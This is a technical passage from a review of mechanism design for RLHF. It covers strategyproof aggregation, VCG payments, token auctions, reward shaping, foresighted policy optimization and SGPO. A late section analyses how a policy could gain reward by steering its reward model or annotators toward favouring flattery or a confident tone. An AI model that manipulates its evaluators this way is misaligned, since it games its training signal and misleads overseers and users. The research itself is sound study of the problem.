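The method assumes that the average feature values policies can achieve form a box, so that raising one feature never requires giving up another. In a box, the best policy pushes each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative. The choice of policy therefore depends only on the sign of the median weight for each feature, which amounts to a majority vote on each one. Exaggerating a weight doesn't change the outcome, and reporting the wrong sign can only make the outcome worse for the person who does it.

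The brevity example doesn't satisfy this assumption because b gains brevity by giving up all its detail. A choice among A, B and C doesn't satisfy it either, because making one response more likely makes another less likely. Many real choices about how a model writes involve similar trade-offs.

If the developer could observe everyone's reported weights exactly, the method would be strategyproof. With estimated weights, errors can flip a sign, and a labeler may gain by allowing for this. The gain is at most

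constant · κᵢ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The factor κᵢ is large when labeler i's comparisons reveal little about some of the policies that the method might choose. Ordinary guarantees for learning from stored data need good coverage only of the best policy. This one needs coverage of all policies, because a lie could lead the method to any of them. If coverage stays the same, collecting 100 times as many comparisons from each labeler cuts the bound to about a tenth.

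When everyone is honest, the shortfall from the best welfare is at most

constant · √(d log(k/δ) / k) + constant · k · κ* · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where κ* measures how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy, for the labeler with the worst coverage. The first term comes from using a median when welfare depends on the mean, and it shrinks as the number of labelers grows. The second comes from estimation errors and grows with the number of labelers. Leaving logarithms aside, a developer who recruits ten times as many labelers needs 100 times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term from growing.

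The first term also depends on the median approaching the mean as the group grows, which happens only if preferences aren't skewed. Suppose 60 percent of labelers give a feature a weight of 0.1 and 40 percent give it −1. The median is 0.1 and the mean is −0.34, however many labelers there are. The method would push the feature to its maximum, although average welfare is highest when the feature is at its minimum. The proof assumes only that extreme weights are rare, so the claim that the policy converges to the best one is too broad. A developer should at least compare the signs of the mean and median before relying on the method.

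### Separate votes and single draws

A box lets people vote on each feature separately. Wojtowicz and colleagues separate the votes in a similar way by treating a model's use as a long series of choices between two responses. They assume that each person's welfare is a weighted sum of features and adds up over all the choices. People can then vote on each choice, and voting honestly is each person's best strategy under any rule in which an extra vote for a response never makes the model less likely to give it. One such rule is to draw one person at random and follow their preferences.

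In the same framework, if training and deployment involve the same mix of choices, RLHF that fits one reward model to pooled comparisons gives each person the same average welfare as they would get if a randomly drawn labeler decided each choice. Pooled RLHF is therefore strategyproof when labelers always choose the response they prefer.

This differs from the Borda example, where six annotators gained by lying, because the developer optimises the policy less strongly. In the framework of Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model chooses between two responses with the probabilities that the reward model predicts, so each vote changes those probabilities slightly. With a weak KL penalty, the policy nearly always gives the highest-scoring response, and a few votes can change which response that is. Optimising less strongly gives annotators less to gain from lying, but users then see more low-scoring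 responses.

People can also exaggerate their preferences because real choices are noisy. Someone who slightly prefers a response might honestly choose it 60 percent of the time, but choosing it every time moves the model further toward what they prefer.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that a rule that draws a person at random can lose almost all the achievable welfare if a few people care intensely about something that everyone else mildly opposes. They found no losses this severe in data on kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and preferences between language-model responses. In those data, people either disagreed mostly about how much things mattered or were not split between a few who cared intensely and many who were mildly opposed. Some of the 2,387 annotators in the language-model data still fared worse under the rule than they would have if the model had chosen at random,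 as some also did under RLHF and under the model with the highest total welfare.

### Paying for influence

Votes and medians keep reports honest by limiting how much strong preferences count. Payments can get people to report truthfully how strong their preferences are. The standard method is the *Vickrey-Clarke-Groves* (VCG) mechanism, which chooses the option with the highest total reported value and charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others.

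Suppose each of the three groups of annotators acts as one participant and can put a money value on each response.

| Group | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C | Others' best total without this group | Others' total from A | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 40 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 12 (from C) | 4 | 8 |
| The 35 | 0 | 9 | 5 | 14 (from A) | 14 | 0 |
| The 25 | 4 | 0 | 7 | 13 (from B) | 10 | 3 |
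| Total | 14 | 13 | 12 | | | |

A has the highest total and wins. Without the group of 40, C would have won and given the other groups 12. A gives them only 4, so the 40 pay the difference of 8. The 35 don't change the result, so they pay nothing.

Lying no longer helps the 35. They could make B win by claiming it is worth 11 to them, but they would then pay 10 for a response worth 9. In general, a participant's value minus their payment equals everyone's total value minus an amount they can't influence. Each participant therefore wants the mechanism to maximise the true total, and an honest report lets it do so.

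Payments add little welfare in this example. Drawing one of the 100 annotators at random would produce a total value of 13.15 on average, compared with 14 with payments. The gain from payments would be larger if a small group had much more at stake.

VCG protects against individual lies but not against collusion. If the 35 and the 25 each claim that C is worth 100 to them, C wins. Removing either group would still leave C ahead, so neither pays anything. The 35 end up with 5 instead of 0, and the 25 with 7 instead of the 1 they had left after paying.

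Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, adapt VCG to a company that fine-tunes one model for several customers, such as hospitals with different specialities. The company announces a training rule and a payment rule. Each customer group then reports its size wᵢ and a reward model. The company trains the model θ to maximise

Σ wᵢ vᵢ(θ) − D(θ)

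where vᵢ is the average reward that a member of group i gets from the model, and D is a penalty for moving away from the starting model, such as a KL penalty.

Without payments, a group can almost always gain by misreporting its preferences. If its true score for its worst response is above zero, it can report a lower one. The trained model then produces that response less often, which raises the group's true average reward whatever the other groups report.

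To calculate a group's payment, the company also trains a model without that group. The group pays the amount by which the rest of the objective, including D, is higher under that model than under the final one. Sun and colleagues prove that this makes honest reporting best for every group and never leaves an honest group worse off than if it paid nothing and got no value. For training with a KL penalty, every other payment rule that makes honest reporting best differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report. A developer who has to pay annotators rather than charge them could therefore offer a flat fee and deduct the VCG payment from it.

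Errors weaken the guarantee only gradually. If the company's version of each reward model is never off by more than ε, a group can gain at most 2wᵢε by lying. For a group of five with scores between 0 and 1 and errors of up to 0.02, the maximum gain is 0.2, compared with a maximum total reward of 5.

Computing the payments is expensive because ten groups require ten extra training runs. The company could save money by using intermediate versions of the final model instead of training a separate model without each group. But a group's report affects those versions, so reporting honestly is no longer guaranteed to be the group's best strategy. The company could instead stop the extra training runs early, which preserves the guarantee but may produce negative payments.

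Sun and colleagues tested the mechanism with Llama-2 7B, an open language model. In one task, a group that wanted harmless answers competed with one that wanted funny answers, and in the other, the groups wanted different qualities in summaries. To save computing power, the researchers blended models trained for each group into a small set of candidates and picked the best one. A group could get a higher reward by inflating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group when there were no payments, but honest reporting gave the best result in every case once payments were added.

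The finding that lying can be profitable is more informative than the success of the payments, because it occurred with real trained models. The payments' success follows largely from the theorem once the set of candidates is fixed. The experiments used reward models in place of the groups, so they give no evidence about whether people would understand the payments well enough to be honest.

### Bidding for the next word

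VCG requires participants to value every possible result, which is unrealistic when the result is a language model's whole distribution over texts. *Mechanism Design for Large Language Models* (Dütting, Mirrokni and colleagues, 2023) proposes an auction that requires much less information. It is for advertisers who want to influence a shared text, such as one advertisement for both an airline and a resort. Each advertiser supplies a language model and a single bid, and the auction runs separately for each *token*, the word or piece of a word that comes next.

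One way to combine the models is to average their next-token probabilities, weighted by the bids. Dütting and colleagues show that a higher bid then always moves the result towards the bidder's own distribution. Averaging the logarithms of the probabilities lacks this property. If two advertisers both want a token half the time but disagree about the others, equal bids can give it a probability of 5/9, more than either wants. An advertiser that raises a very low bid to match its rival's therefore moves the token's probability away from the half it wants.

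The payment is modelled on a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won. Suppose one advertiser wants the word "beach" with probability 0.8, its rival wants it with probability 0.2, and the only alternative is "flight". Both bid 1, so the combined probability of "beach" is 0.5. The auction draws a random number between 0 and 1 and chooses "flight" if the combined probability of "flight" exceeds that number, and "beach" otherwise. If the number is 0.6, the first advertiser gets "beach" by bidding 1 but would have got "flight" with any bid below 0.5, so it pays 0.5. If the number is above 0.8, the advertiser would have got "beach" even with a bid of zero, so it pays nothing.

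The auction assumes that advertisers submit honest models. Dütting and colleagues argue that advertisers could hardly work out how to distort a model's probabilities, word by word, to get a better text. But this is easy for a single word. The first advertiser could submit a model that always outputs "beach", which would raise the word's combined probability from 0.5 to 0.6, closer to the advertiser's true target of 0.8. This is the same exaggeration that moved the mean of the three raters. The auction also ignores readers' preferences unless somebody bids on their behalf.

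### When honest answers take effort

An annotator has to read both responses carefully to learn which one they prefer, so clicking at random saves time even if lying brings no benefit. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback*, treat effort and honesty as separate choices that the developer has to reward. They define three properties that a payment scheme should have, concerning uninformed answers, honest reporting and effort. They propose a scheme called Acyclic Peer Agreement, which they hope to prove has all three.

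Paying people for agreement is risky when they disagree. Suppose the developer pays each of the 100 annotators for matching a randomly chosen colleague on A against B. One of the 35 who prefer B would match 34 of 99 colleagues by answering honestly and 65 by choosing A. This annotator therefore expects to earn more by joining the majority, and the developer does not learn their actual preference.

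*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points to older methods of paying people for honest opinions when no right answer is known. In one of them, Bayesian truth serum, people give their own answer and predict how others will answer. They earn a reward if their answer turns out to be more common than the group predicted. An annotator who prefers B can therefore earn money for saying so, as long as B is more popular than people expect.

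Developers can also reward honest workers by giving their answers more influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) models a platform that collects preferences from the same workers over many rounds and weights their answers. In this paper, a mechanism is truthful if honest feedback earns a worker more long-term influence or payment than misreporting does. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe an earlier scheme of this kind that identifies the most accurate labeler over time. Accuracy is a sensible basis for influence when a question has a right answer, but if the 100 annotators just have different tastes, it isn't clear whom the developer should call accurate.

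These schemes also require identifying and paying the same people repeatedly. *Users as Annotators* (2025) considers feedback from ordinary, anonymous chatbot users, for whom contracts, performance tests and questions with known answers are impractical. It instead uses the difference in performance between models to judge how reliable a user's comparisons are, then filters or weights them accordingly. This can help remove careless answers, but a user who reads carefully and lies may look reliable.

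## Training when the policy and the reward model shape each other

Honest annotators can judge only the responses they see. When a developer repeats RLHF, those responses come from the current policy, so the policy and the reward model shape each other. Either can be the Leader in the Stackelberg game.

### Choosing scores with the policy in mind

In PARL, the reward model goes first. Let ν be its parameters and θ*(ν) the parameters of the best policy for that reward. Chakraborty and colleagues apply this to RLHF by having the Leader solve

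max over ν of E[log P_ν(the annotator's choice)], with both responses drawn from the policy θ*(ν)

Here P_ν is the probability that the reward model assigns to the annotator's choice. Ordinary reward training maximises the same quantity but treats the response pairs as fixed. In PARL, changing ν also changes the policy, and therefore the pairs, so the gradient has an extra term for this effect.

Calculating that term requires inverting the *Hessian*, the table of second derivatives of the policy's objective. For a policy with a billion parameters, the table would have 10¹⁸ entries. PARL was tested on simulated robots, where it needed up to 63 percent fewer samples than earlier methods to solve a task.

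Anticipating the policy's response doesn't guarantee a better policy, because this objective favours comparisons that are easy to predict. Take B and C from the example with 100 annotators, 75 of whom prefer B. Suppose the reference policy gives the two equally often and the policy trains with a KL penalty at τ = 1. The accurate gap between their scores is ln 3, or about 1.10, which leads the policy to give B 75 percent of the time. But the objective is highest at a gap of about 0.85, where the policy gives B only 70 percent of the time. The smaller gap predicts choices between B and C slightly less well, but it leads the policy to produce more pairs that contain both. Choices in those pairs are easier to predict than choices between two identical responses, which the annotator can only make at random. PARL also lets the designer score the policy's behaviour directly, which avoids this problem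 if a good score is available.

### Exaggerating a reward to overcome the starting model

Wang and colleagues avoid the Hessian by using the exact solution to the RLHF problem with a KL penalty. They assume the reward provider already has a good model of the user's utility, u(y), and ask which reward r(y) the provider should supply.

In their example, a base model answers a political question with a left-leaning response 90 percent of the time and a neutral one 10 percent of the time. The user values the left-leaning response at 1 and the neutral one at 2. With τ = 1, training on these values multiplies the odds of the neutral response by e, or about 2.7, which raises its probability from 10 to 23 percent. If the provider instead sets the rewards to 0 and 3, the odds rise by a factor of e³, or about 20, and the neutral response appears 69 percent of the time. The user's average utility is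 1.23 with the true rewards and 1.69 with the exaggerated ones. Annotators who overstate a preference may benefit themselves in the same way.

Without a limit, the provider would exaggerate forever. Wang and colleagues therefore require every reward to lie between 0 and a bound B, which also limits how far the policy can move from the base model. They prove that the best reward is then a threshold:

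r(y) = B if u(y) > m, and r(y) = 0 if u(y) < m

where m is the average utility of the policy that trains on this reward. A response exactly at the threshold can have any reward in the range.

The proof depends on how the user's average utility U changes when the provider raises the reward for one response:

dU / dr(y) = π(y) · (u(y) − U) / τ

Raising r(y) makes the policy produce y more often and every other response less often. This helps exactly when y is better than the policy's current average, so the provider should set the reward to B for every response above that average and to 0 for the rest.

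Suppose a base model gives an excellent response 10 percent of the time, a good one 30 percent and a poor one 60 percent, with utilities of 1, 0.8 and 0. The table uses B = 2.

| Reward | Excellent | Good | Poor | Average utility | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True utility, τ = 1 | 18% | 43% | 39% | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| 2 for excellent only, τ = 1 | 45% | 18% | 37% | 0.60 | 0.41 |
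| 2 for excellent and good, τ = 1 | 21% | 62% | 17% | 0.707 | 0.39 |
| True utility, τ = 0.444 | 28% | 54% | 18% | 0.714 | 0.39 |

The third reward is the optimal threshold because excellent and good responses are worth more than the resulting average of 0.707, and poor ones are worth less. Rewarding only the excellent response does worse because the base model rarely produces it.

However, the last row shows that training on the true utility with a smaller penalty moves the policy equally far from the base model and gives slightly more utility. This holds in general, because the policy that maximises E[u(y)] − τ KL has the highest utility of any policy with the same or lower KL divergence. The threshold is optimal when the provider must keep the reward within a bound and can't change τ. A bound is also useful when the provider's estimate of u may contain large errors, since it limits how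 much one overrated response can gain.

### Finding the threshold

The threshold depends on the policy and the policy depends on the threshold, but the provider can find both without training a policy. Let k = exp(B/τ), the factor by which the full reward raises a response's weight. Wang and colleagues define

F(m) = E[w(y) · (u(y) − m)]

where y comes from the base model, and w(y) is k if u(y) is at least m and 1 otherwise. This function falls steadily as m rises, and it equals zero only at the optimal threshold. The provider can therefore use *bisection*, which repeatedly halves an interval that contains the answer. In the example above, F(0.5) is 0.73, so the threshold is above 0.5. F(0.75) is −0.15, so it is below 0.75. F(0.625) is 0.29, so it lies between 0.625 and 0.75, and further steps converge to 0.707. For a real prompt, the provider estimates F from a sample of the base model's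 responses.

A hard threshold can turn tiny differences in utility into large differences in how often the policy gives each response. Suppose the provider uses the average vote shares of the 100 annotators as utilities, which are 0.517 for A, 0.533 for B and 0.450 for C, and the base model gives all three equally often. If k is below 4, A and B are both above the threshold, and at k = 3 the policy gives each of them 43 percent of the time and C 14 percent. If k is above 4, A falls below the threshold, and at k = 5 the policy gives B 71 percent of the time and A and C 14 percent each.

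Wang and colleagues therefore also propose a soft version:

r(y) = B · σ(α(u(y) − m))

At α = 0 every response gets the same reward, so the policy stays at the base model. As α grows, the reward approaches the hard threshold.

### Tests of the shaped reward

The experiments steer a fixed language model while it writes, instead of retraining it. ARGS uses the reward model to score the most likely next tokens, and controlled decoding uses a network that predicts the reward of the finished response. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a set of conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness, and from SHP, a set of Reddit posts. The baseline methods rescale rewards by their range or by their mean and standard deviation. The last column shows how often GPT-4 rated the answer from the soft threshold at least as highly as the one from the unshaped reward.

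| Test | Base model | Unshaped reward | Better rival | Soft threshold | Wins and ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF, ARGS | 2.76 | 3.23 | 3.24 | 3.33 | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 2.76 | 3.09 | 3.17 | 3.23 | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP, ARGS | 2.95 | 3.26 | 3.15 | 3.40 | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-8B, SHP, controlled decoding | 2.95 | 3.10 | 3.09 | 3.37 | 64.0% |
| Llama3-8B, HH-RLHF, ARGS | −0.24 | 1.87 | 1.84 | 2.04 | 59.3% |
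| Llama3-8B, SHP, ARGS | 1.62 | 2.97 | 3.20 | 3.29 | 66.7% |

The soft threshold gets the highest average reward in every test. The researchers used the reward strength, 1/τ, that worked best for the unshaped method across all methods, so a badly tuned penalty for the unshaped method doesn't explain the gains.

The GPT-4 results are harder to interpret because they count ties as successes. The average across the six tests was 66.8 percent, but two equally good methods would each score 67 percent if a third of the comparisons were ties. Ties are likely when a judge gives scores from 1 to 10. Without knowing how many there were, we can conclude that the shaped answers were seldom worse, but not how often they were better.

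In their experiments, Wang and colleagues also departed from the theorem by capping k at 2 for numerical stability, which lowers the threshold. In the example with three responses, it would fall from 0.71 to 0.49. The threshold's exact position still seems to matter, because using the average reward of the sampled responses instead lowered the SHP results from 3.40 to 3.30 with ARGS and from 3.37 to 3.18 with controlled decoding.

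The method could merely exploit the reward model that guides it, so a second reward model scored the answers as a partial check. The soft threshold still beat the unshaped reward in all three tests. The gain was smallest, from −4.58 to −4.52, for two reward models that disagreed on 40 percent of comparisons. The method amplifies whatever preferences the guiding model encodes, so it helps the user only where that model is right.

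Bounding rewards did help. As the researchers increased the reward strength in ARGS without a bound, the reward model's scores rose, but GPT-4 came to rate fewer than 40 percent of the answers at least as highly as the base model's. Capping each token's reward at 2 prevented this.

### A Leader that changes its own target

A small game shows what changes when the policy leads. The Leader chooses a number x and pays the cost

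J(x, y) = (x − 1)²/2 + xy

The Follower wants to match the Leader, so it minimises L(x, y) = (y − x)²/2 and responds with y = x.

Suppose the two take turns, and the Leader treats the latest y as fixed. The slope of the Leader's cost is then x − 1 + y. If the Leader starts at 0 and each time moves downhill by a quarter of this slope, x goes to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and settles at 1/2, where the slope is zero and the cost is 0.375. This is the same kind of resting point as a performatively stable model.

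A Leader who knows that y will equal x faces the cost (x − 1)²/2 + x², which is lowest at x = 1/3, where it equals 0.333. At x = 1/2, the Leader can't reduce its cost by changing x if y stays fixed, but it can by lowering x, because y will fall too.

The chain rule separates the two effects:

dJ/dx = ∂J/∂x + (∂J/∂y) · (dy/dx) = (x − 1 + y) + x · 1

Alternating updates use only the first part. The second part depends on how the Follower reacts, which follows from the Follower's own problem. At its best response, ∂L/∂y is zero, and it must remain zero when x changes. This gives

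dy/dx = −(∂²L/∂x∂y) / (∂²L/∂y²) = −(−1)/1 = 1

With y = x, the whole derivative is 3x − 1, which is zero at 1/3.

### The steering term

The same calculation applies to RLHF, with the policy's parameters θ in place of x and the reward model's parameters φ in place of y. J is now the average reward minus the KL penalty, which the policy maximises, and L is the reward model's loss on the policy's responses. If φ*(θ) is the reward model that results from retraining on those responses, the policy's full gradient is

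∂J/∂θ − (∂J/∂φ) · (∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ · (∂²L/∂φ∂θ)

Standard RLHF uses the first term. Gauthier and colleagues call the second the *parameter-steering* gradient because it measures how the policy's responses change the reward model. PARL's gradient has the same structure with the roles reversed, so it needs the Hessian of the policy's objective instead of the Hessian of the reward model's loss. STA-RLHF also makes the policy the Leader, but Gauthier and colleagues report that it uses nested gradient steps and does not derive this formula.

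They make the second term easier to interpret with an *influence function*, a tool from statistics that measures how much a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more:

I(y) = −(∂²L/∂φ²)⁻¹ ∇ℓ(y)

Here ∇ℓ(y) is the gradient of the reward model's loss on response y. Leaving out the prompt, the full gradient is what ordinary RLHF would use if the reward were

r̃(y) = r(y) + g · I(y)

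where g is the gradient of the reward model's score with respect to φ, averaged over the policy's current responses. The added term estimates how much one more label on y would raise the scores of everything the policy now produces.

Suppose a reward model can't distinguish careful answers from flattering ones, so it gives both the same score. Annotators rate careful answers 0.8 and flattering ones 0.5. If the policy produces them equally often, retraining sets the shared score to 0.65, and standard RLHF doesn't favor either kind. An extra careful answer raises the shared score in proportion to 0.8 − 0.65, and an extra flattering one lowers it by the same amount. Adding these effects to the shared score gives r̃ = 0.8 for careful answers and 0.5 for flattering ones, which match the annotators' ratings. At τ = 0.1, a policy trained on r̃ gives careful answers 95 percent of the time.

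If a reward model minimises squared error and has an unpenalised constant term, its average score on the training responses equals their average rating, even if the model is too simple to rate each response correctly. A policy trained to account fully for retraining therefore still maximises the annotators' average rating minus the KL penalty.

The steering term disappears when the reward model fits every rating exactly, because each response's loss then has a gradient of zero. Anticipation therefore matters most when the reward model is too simple to fit the ratings or has not yet been updated on the policy's current responses.

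### What the derivation assumes

The derivation requires the reward model's loss to be strongly convex, so that the reward model has a single best response that changes smoothly with the policy. If retraining can end at several equally good reward models, the formula doesn't determine which one the policy update should account for.

Gauthier and colleagues checked the condition on a small neural network, and it failed at all 81 points they measured. They also compared the steering gradient computed with the inverse Hessian to a version that omits the Hessian. The two pointed in almost the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. This supports using the simpler calculation to approximate the formula. But when the loss is not convex, the formula may not describe how retraining would change the reward model, so their agreement does not prove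 that either gradient is right.

The threshold reward doesn't have this difficulty, because the KL penalty gives the policy exactly one best response to any reward.

### How standard training can go wrong

Gauthier and colleagues call one failure of training without the steering term *alignment collapse*. A reward model's score is the true utility plus an error, and the policy's gradient doesn't separate the two. Training therefore shifts the policy towards responses that the reward model overrates. Retraining the reward model may correct those scores, but by then the policy has moved, and further training shifts it towards other overrated responses.

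They demonstrate this in a setting where each response is a list of ten numbers and true utility peaks at one point. The reward model was a network with two layers of 32 units, and a program with access to the true utility supplied the ratings in place of annotators. Under standard training, the policy's responses approached the peak, then drifted away. When training included a correction for steering, they converged close to the peak.

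Simpler remedies also worked in this setting. Enlarging the layers to 256 units largely eliminated the collapse, as did keeping all past training data instead of only the latest 50 examples. Keeping the latest 500 did not reliably help. These results fit the formula, since a reward model with enough capacity and data makes smaller errors for the policy to exploit.

Gauthier and colleagues also prove that standard training can settle on a poor response when the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features. In their proof, the policy always gives its single best response, and each retraining step uses only that response. Retraining then changes the size of the reward model's weights but not their proportions, so the policy stays on the line set by the initial weights and moves past the best point on it. This setting makes such a collapse unusually likely, because the policy never varies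 its response and annotators have nothing else to rate.

### Foresighted policy optimization

*Foresighted policy optimization*, or FPO, adds the steering term back, multiplied by a weight γ. It has three forms.

The exact form adds γ g · I(y) to the reward. It requires the inverse Hessian and the true ratings, so it is impractical for a language model.

The relaxed form drops the Hessian and considers only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For squared error, the correction is

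−(r(y) − U(y)) · ‖∇r(y)‖²

where U(y) is the true utility and the last factor is the squared length of the score's gradient. Overrated responses lose reward and underrated ones gain it. This form still requires the true utility.

The lookahead form replaces the unknown error with the change in the response's score between two versions of the reward model. If retraining lowers a score, the earlier score was probably too high.

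| | First response | Second response |
|---|---|---|
| Current score | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| True utility | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Relaxed correction, if ‖∇r‖² = 4 | −4 | +2 |
| Corrected score at γ = 0.1 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| Score after one training step of size 0.05 | 2.8 | 2.6 |

Standard training favours the first response, and the relaxed form favours the second. In the lookahead form, the first response's score falls by 0.2 and the second's rises by 0.1. These changes are the relaxed form's corrections multiplied by the step size, so with a suitable weight the lookahead form also favours the second response, without requiring the true utility. In practice, the reward model usually trains on other responses between the two versions, which makes the estimate less exact.

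For comparisons, the correction depends on how far the reward model overestimates the probability that people prefer one response to another. In the example with 100 annotators, when all pairs are equally common, the fitted scores overestimate by 17 the number of annotators who prefer B to A and underestimate by 17 the number who prefer B to C. If B faces A and C equally often, the two corrections cancel. A larger reward model can't remove these errors, because no set of scores can reproduce a preference cycle. Pásztor and colleagues note more generally that training loops between a policy and a reward model still rely on a single score for each response.

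### The test on language models

Gauthier and colleagues compared standard training with the relaxed and lookahead forms on the small language model Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. In each of 500 rounds, the model wrote eight short answers to a prompt, and the researchers trained it on the one that scored highest after any correction. They then retrained the final layer of the reward model on a comparison between that answer and one from a fixed copy of Llama-3.2-1B. They also used that copy in place of annotators.

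They tested the results on the 817 questions of TruthfulQA, which includes many common misconceptions. Another model, Qwen3.5-9B, judged the answers.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against standard training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against standard training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

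The relaxed form clearly leads, but it has an advantage unrelated to foresight. It gets the simulated annotator's judgment on all eight answers before choosing one, while standard training gets a judgment only on the answer it has already chosen. A fair test of foresight would include a method that picks the answer the simulated annotator rates highest.

The lookahead form doesn't have this advantage, and its result is much weaker. Its win rate is 52.5 percent if ties count as half a win. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. The researchers also trained each method only once, so the p-value doesn't account for variation between training runs.

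The lookahead estimate agreed with the simulated annotator on the direction of the reward model's errors 92.7 percent of the time, and it changed which answer the researchers trained on in 224 of the 500 rounds. The gap between the two forms may therefore come from the size of the corrections.

The results are harder to interpret because the simulated annotator rated an answer by how probable its words were under the fixed copy of Llama, which is closer to a measure of fluency than of truth. Relaxed FPO may have done well on TruthfulQA partly because it kept the model close to its starting point. Gauthier and colleagues compared the three trained models only with one another, so their results don't show whether any of them was more truthful than the model before training.

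Relaxed FPO also declined to answer in four of the ten published examples, including one that asked which Gulf state has "United" in its name. The judge had instructions to penalise confident false statements, which favours a model that says it has no information.

### When the policy can influence its evaluators

Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy that accounts for steering corrects itself, because it avoids responses that the reward model overrates. They also observe that the steering term gives a bonus to responses that push the reward model towards overrating them. Both statements follow from the same formula, because the term rewards a response when its label will raise the reward model's scores, which is desirable only if the label is right.

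In the example with careful and flattering answers, suppose annotators rate flattering answers 0.9, although those answers are still worth only 0.5. The reward model still gives both kinds the same score, so standard training still produces them equally often. With the steering term, r̃ is 0.9 for flattering answers and 0.8 for careful ones, and at τ = 0.1 the policy produces flattering answers 73 percent of the time. The steering term, which led to 95 percent careful answers when the ratings were accurate, now makes the policy worse than standard training does.

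A more capable reward model would learn to score flattery at 0.9, and standard training would then produce just as much of it. Annotators' mistakes can therefore reach the policy without foresight, but foresight lets the policy exploit those mistakes even when the reward model can't represent them.

There is a further risk if annotators' standards change with what they read. The exact and relaxed forms treat the true ratings as fixed, so they give no credit for changing them. The lookahead form measures only whether a score has risen. If annotators come to like a confident tone more, the scores of confident answers rise from one version of the reward model to the next, and the lookahead form treats those answers as previously underrated. It then encourages the policy to produce more of them, which may strengthen the annotators' new taste.

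The published experiments don't test whether a policy influences its evaluators, because their simulated annotator never changes and its ratings are correct by definition. A developer who worries about this influence could first try using a larger reward model and keeping all past comparisons. These steps removed most of the collapse in the small experiments, and they don't reward the policy for influencing its evaluators.

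## Guarding against errors in preference data and evaluators

Keeping every past comparison doesn't help if the comparisons are wrong or omit responses that a policy will later produce. Some researchers therefore use the Follower to model error. It shifts the preference data, picks a pessimistic reward, or looks for comparisons that preference models are likely to misjudge. How well this protects against error depends on which errors the Follower can represent and how large they can be.

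### Moving the gaps

Direct preference optimization (DPO) gives each response an implied score, τ log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which is high if training has made the response more likely. The *gap* ξ of a training pair is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, and training maximises the average of log σ(ξ).

In Stackelberg game preference optimization (SGPO), the policy leads and the Follower shifts the distribution of these gaps. Chu and colleagues limit the shift with the *Wasserstein distance*, which is the least work needed to turn one distribution into another, counting work as probability times the distance it moves. Take four training pairs with gaps of 2, 1, 0.5 and −0.5, each with probability ¼. Moving the second gap from 1 to 0.6 costs ¼ × 0.4 = 0.1. Lowering all four gaps by 0.1 also costs 0.1. A Follower with a limit of ε = 0.1 could do either. The policy solves

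max over π, min over α of E[log σ(ξ)], with ξ drawn from α

where α can be any distribution within ε of the policy's own gaps on the training pairs.

The Follower does the most damage by moving a tiny amount of probability a very long way. In the example, lowering the −0.5 gap to −0.9 reduces the policy's payoff by 0.067. Moving 1 percent of the probability from −0.5 to −10.5 counts as an equally large change but reduces the payoff by 0.095. Moving even smaller amounts further brings the loss closer to 0.1 without reaching it, so the Follower has no exact best response. The proof that an equilibrium exists therefore works only if the gaps have a fixed range.

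Chu and colleagues show that without such a range, the worst-case payoff is the ordinary average minus ε. This undermines the method, because subtracting the same constant from every policy's payoff doesn't change which policy is best, so SGPO and DPO choose the same one. With the 100 annotators and all pairs equally common, both would still favour B.

### What the guarantee covers

The main theorem concerns *regret*, the difference between a policy's payoff on the shifted data and the best payoff any policy could get there. Chu and colleagues state that SGPO's regret is at most 2ε for any shift within ε. They put DPO's regret at δ − 2ε or more, where δ is the size of the shift. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.5, SGPO's regret would be at most 0.02 and DPO's at least 0.48.

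This contrast can't be right when the gaps are unbounded, since the two methods then produce the same policy. It also compares bounds for different shifts, since the SGPO bound covers shifts up to ε and the DPO bound matters only for larger ones. The DPO bound needs a further assumption that appears only in the appendix. The definition of regret is also a problem because the payoff depends only on the gaps. Once the shifted gaps are fixed, every policy gets the same payoff and has zero regret.

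A shift of size ε lowers a policy's payoff by at most ε, because the slope of log σ never exceeds 1. But this bound applies to every policy, including one trained with DPO.

The size of ε also limits how many reversed labels it can cover. If every gap is 1, reversing a label moves that pair's gap from 1 to −1, a distance of 2. An ε of 0.01, the default that Chu and colleagues recommend, then covers reversals in 0.5 percent of pairs, or 10 labels out of 2,000. This limit applies whether annotators make mistakes or misreport on purpose, so that ε would cover only a very small group of coordinated liars.

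### Training on the model's own labels

The practical algorithm, Stackelberg self-annotated preference optimization (SSAPO), starts from a few labelled comparisons and lets the model label the rest:

1. Train the starting model with DPO on 2,000 labelled pairs.
2. Generate two responses to each of several thousand new prompts, and label the one with the higher implied score as chosen.
3. Compute the gaps and solve for the worst-case distribution within ε. To make this tractable, the algorithm replaces the curved loss with six straight lines and handles the pairs in groups of 100.
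4. Update the policy using the worst-case distribution, then return to step 2 with new prompts.

In step 2, the model labels each pair using its own scores. If training has doubled the probability of one response and halved that of the other, then at τ = 0.1 their scores are 0.07 and −0.07, and the model labels the first as chosen. Every new pair therefore starts with a positive gap, whether or not people would agree with the label.

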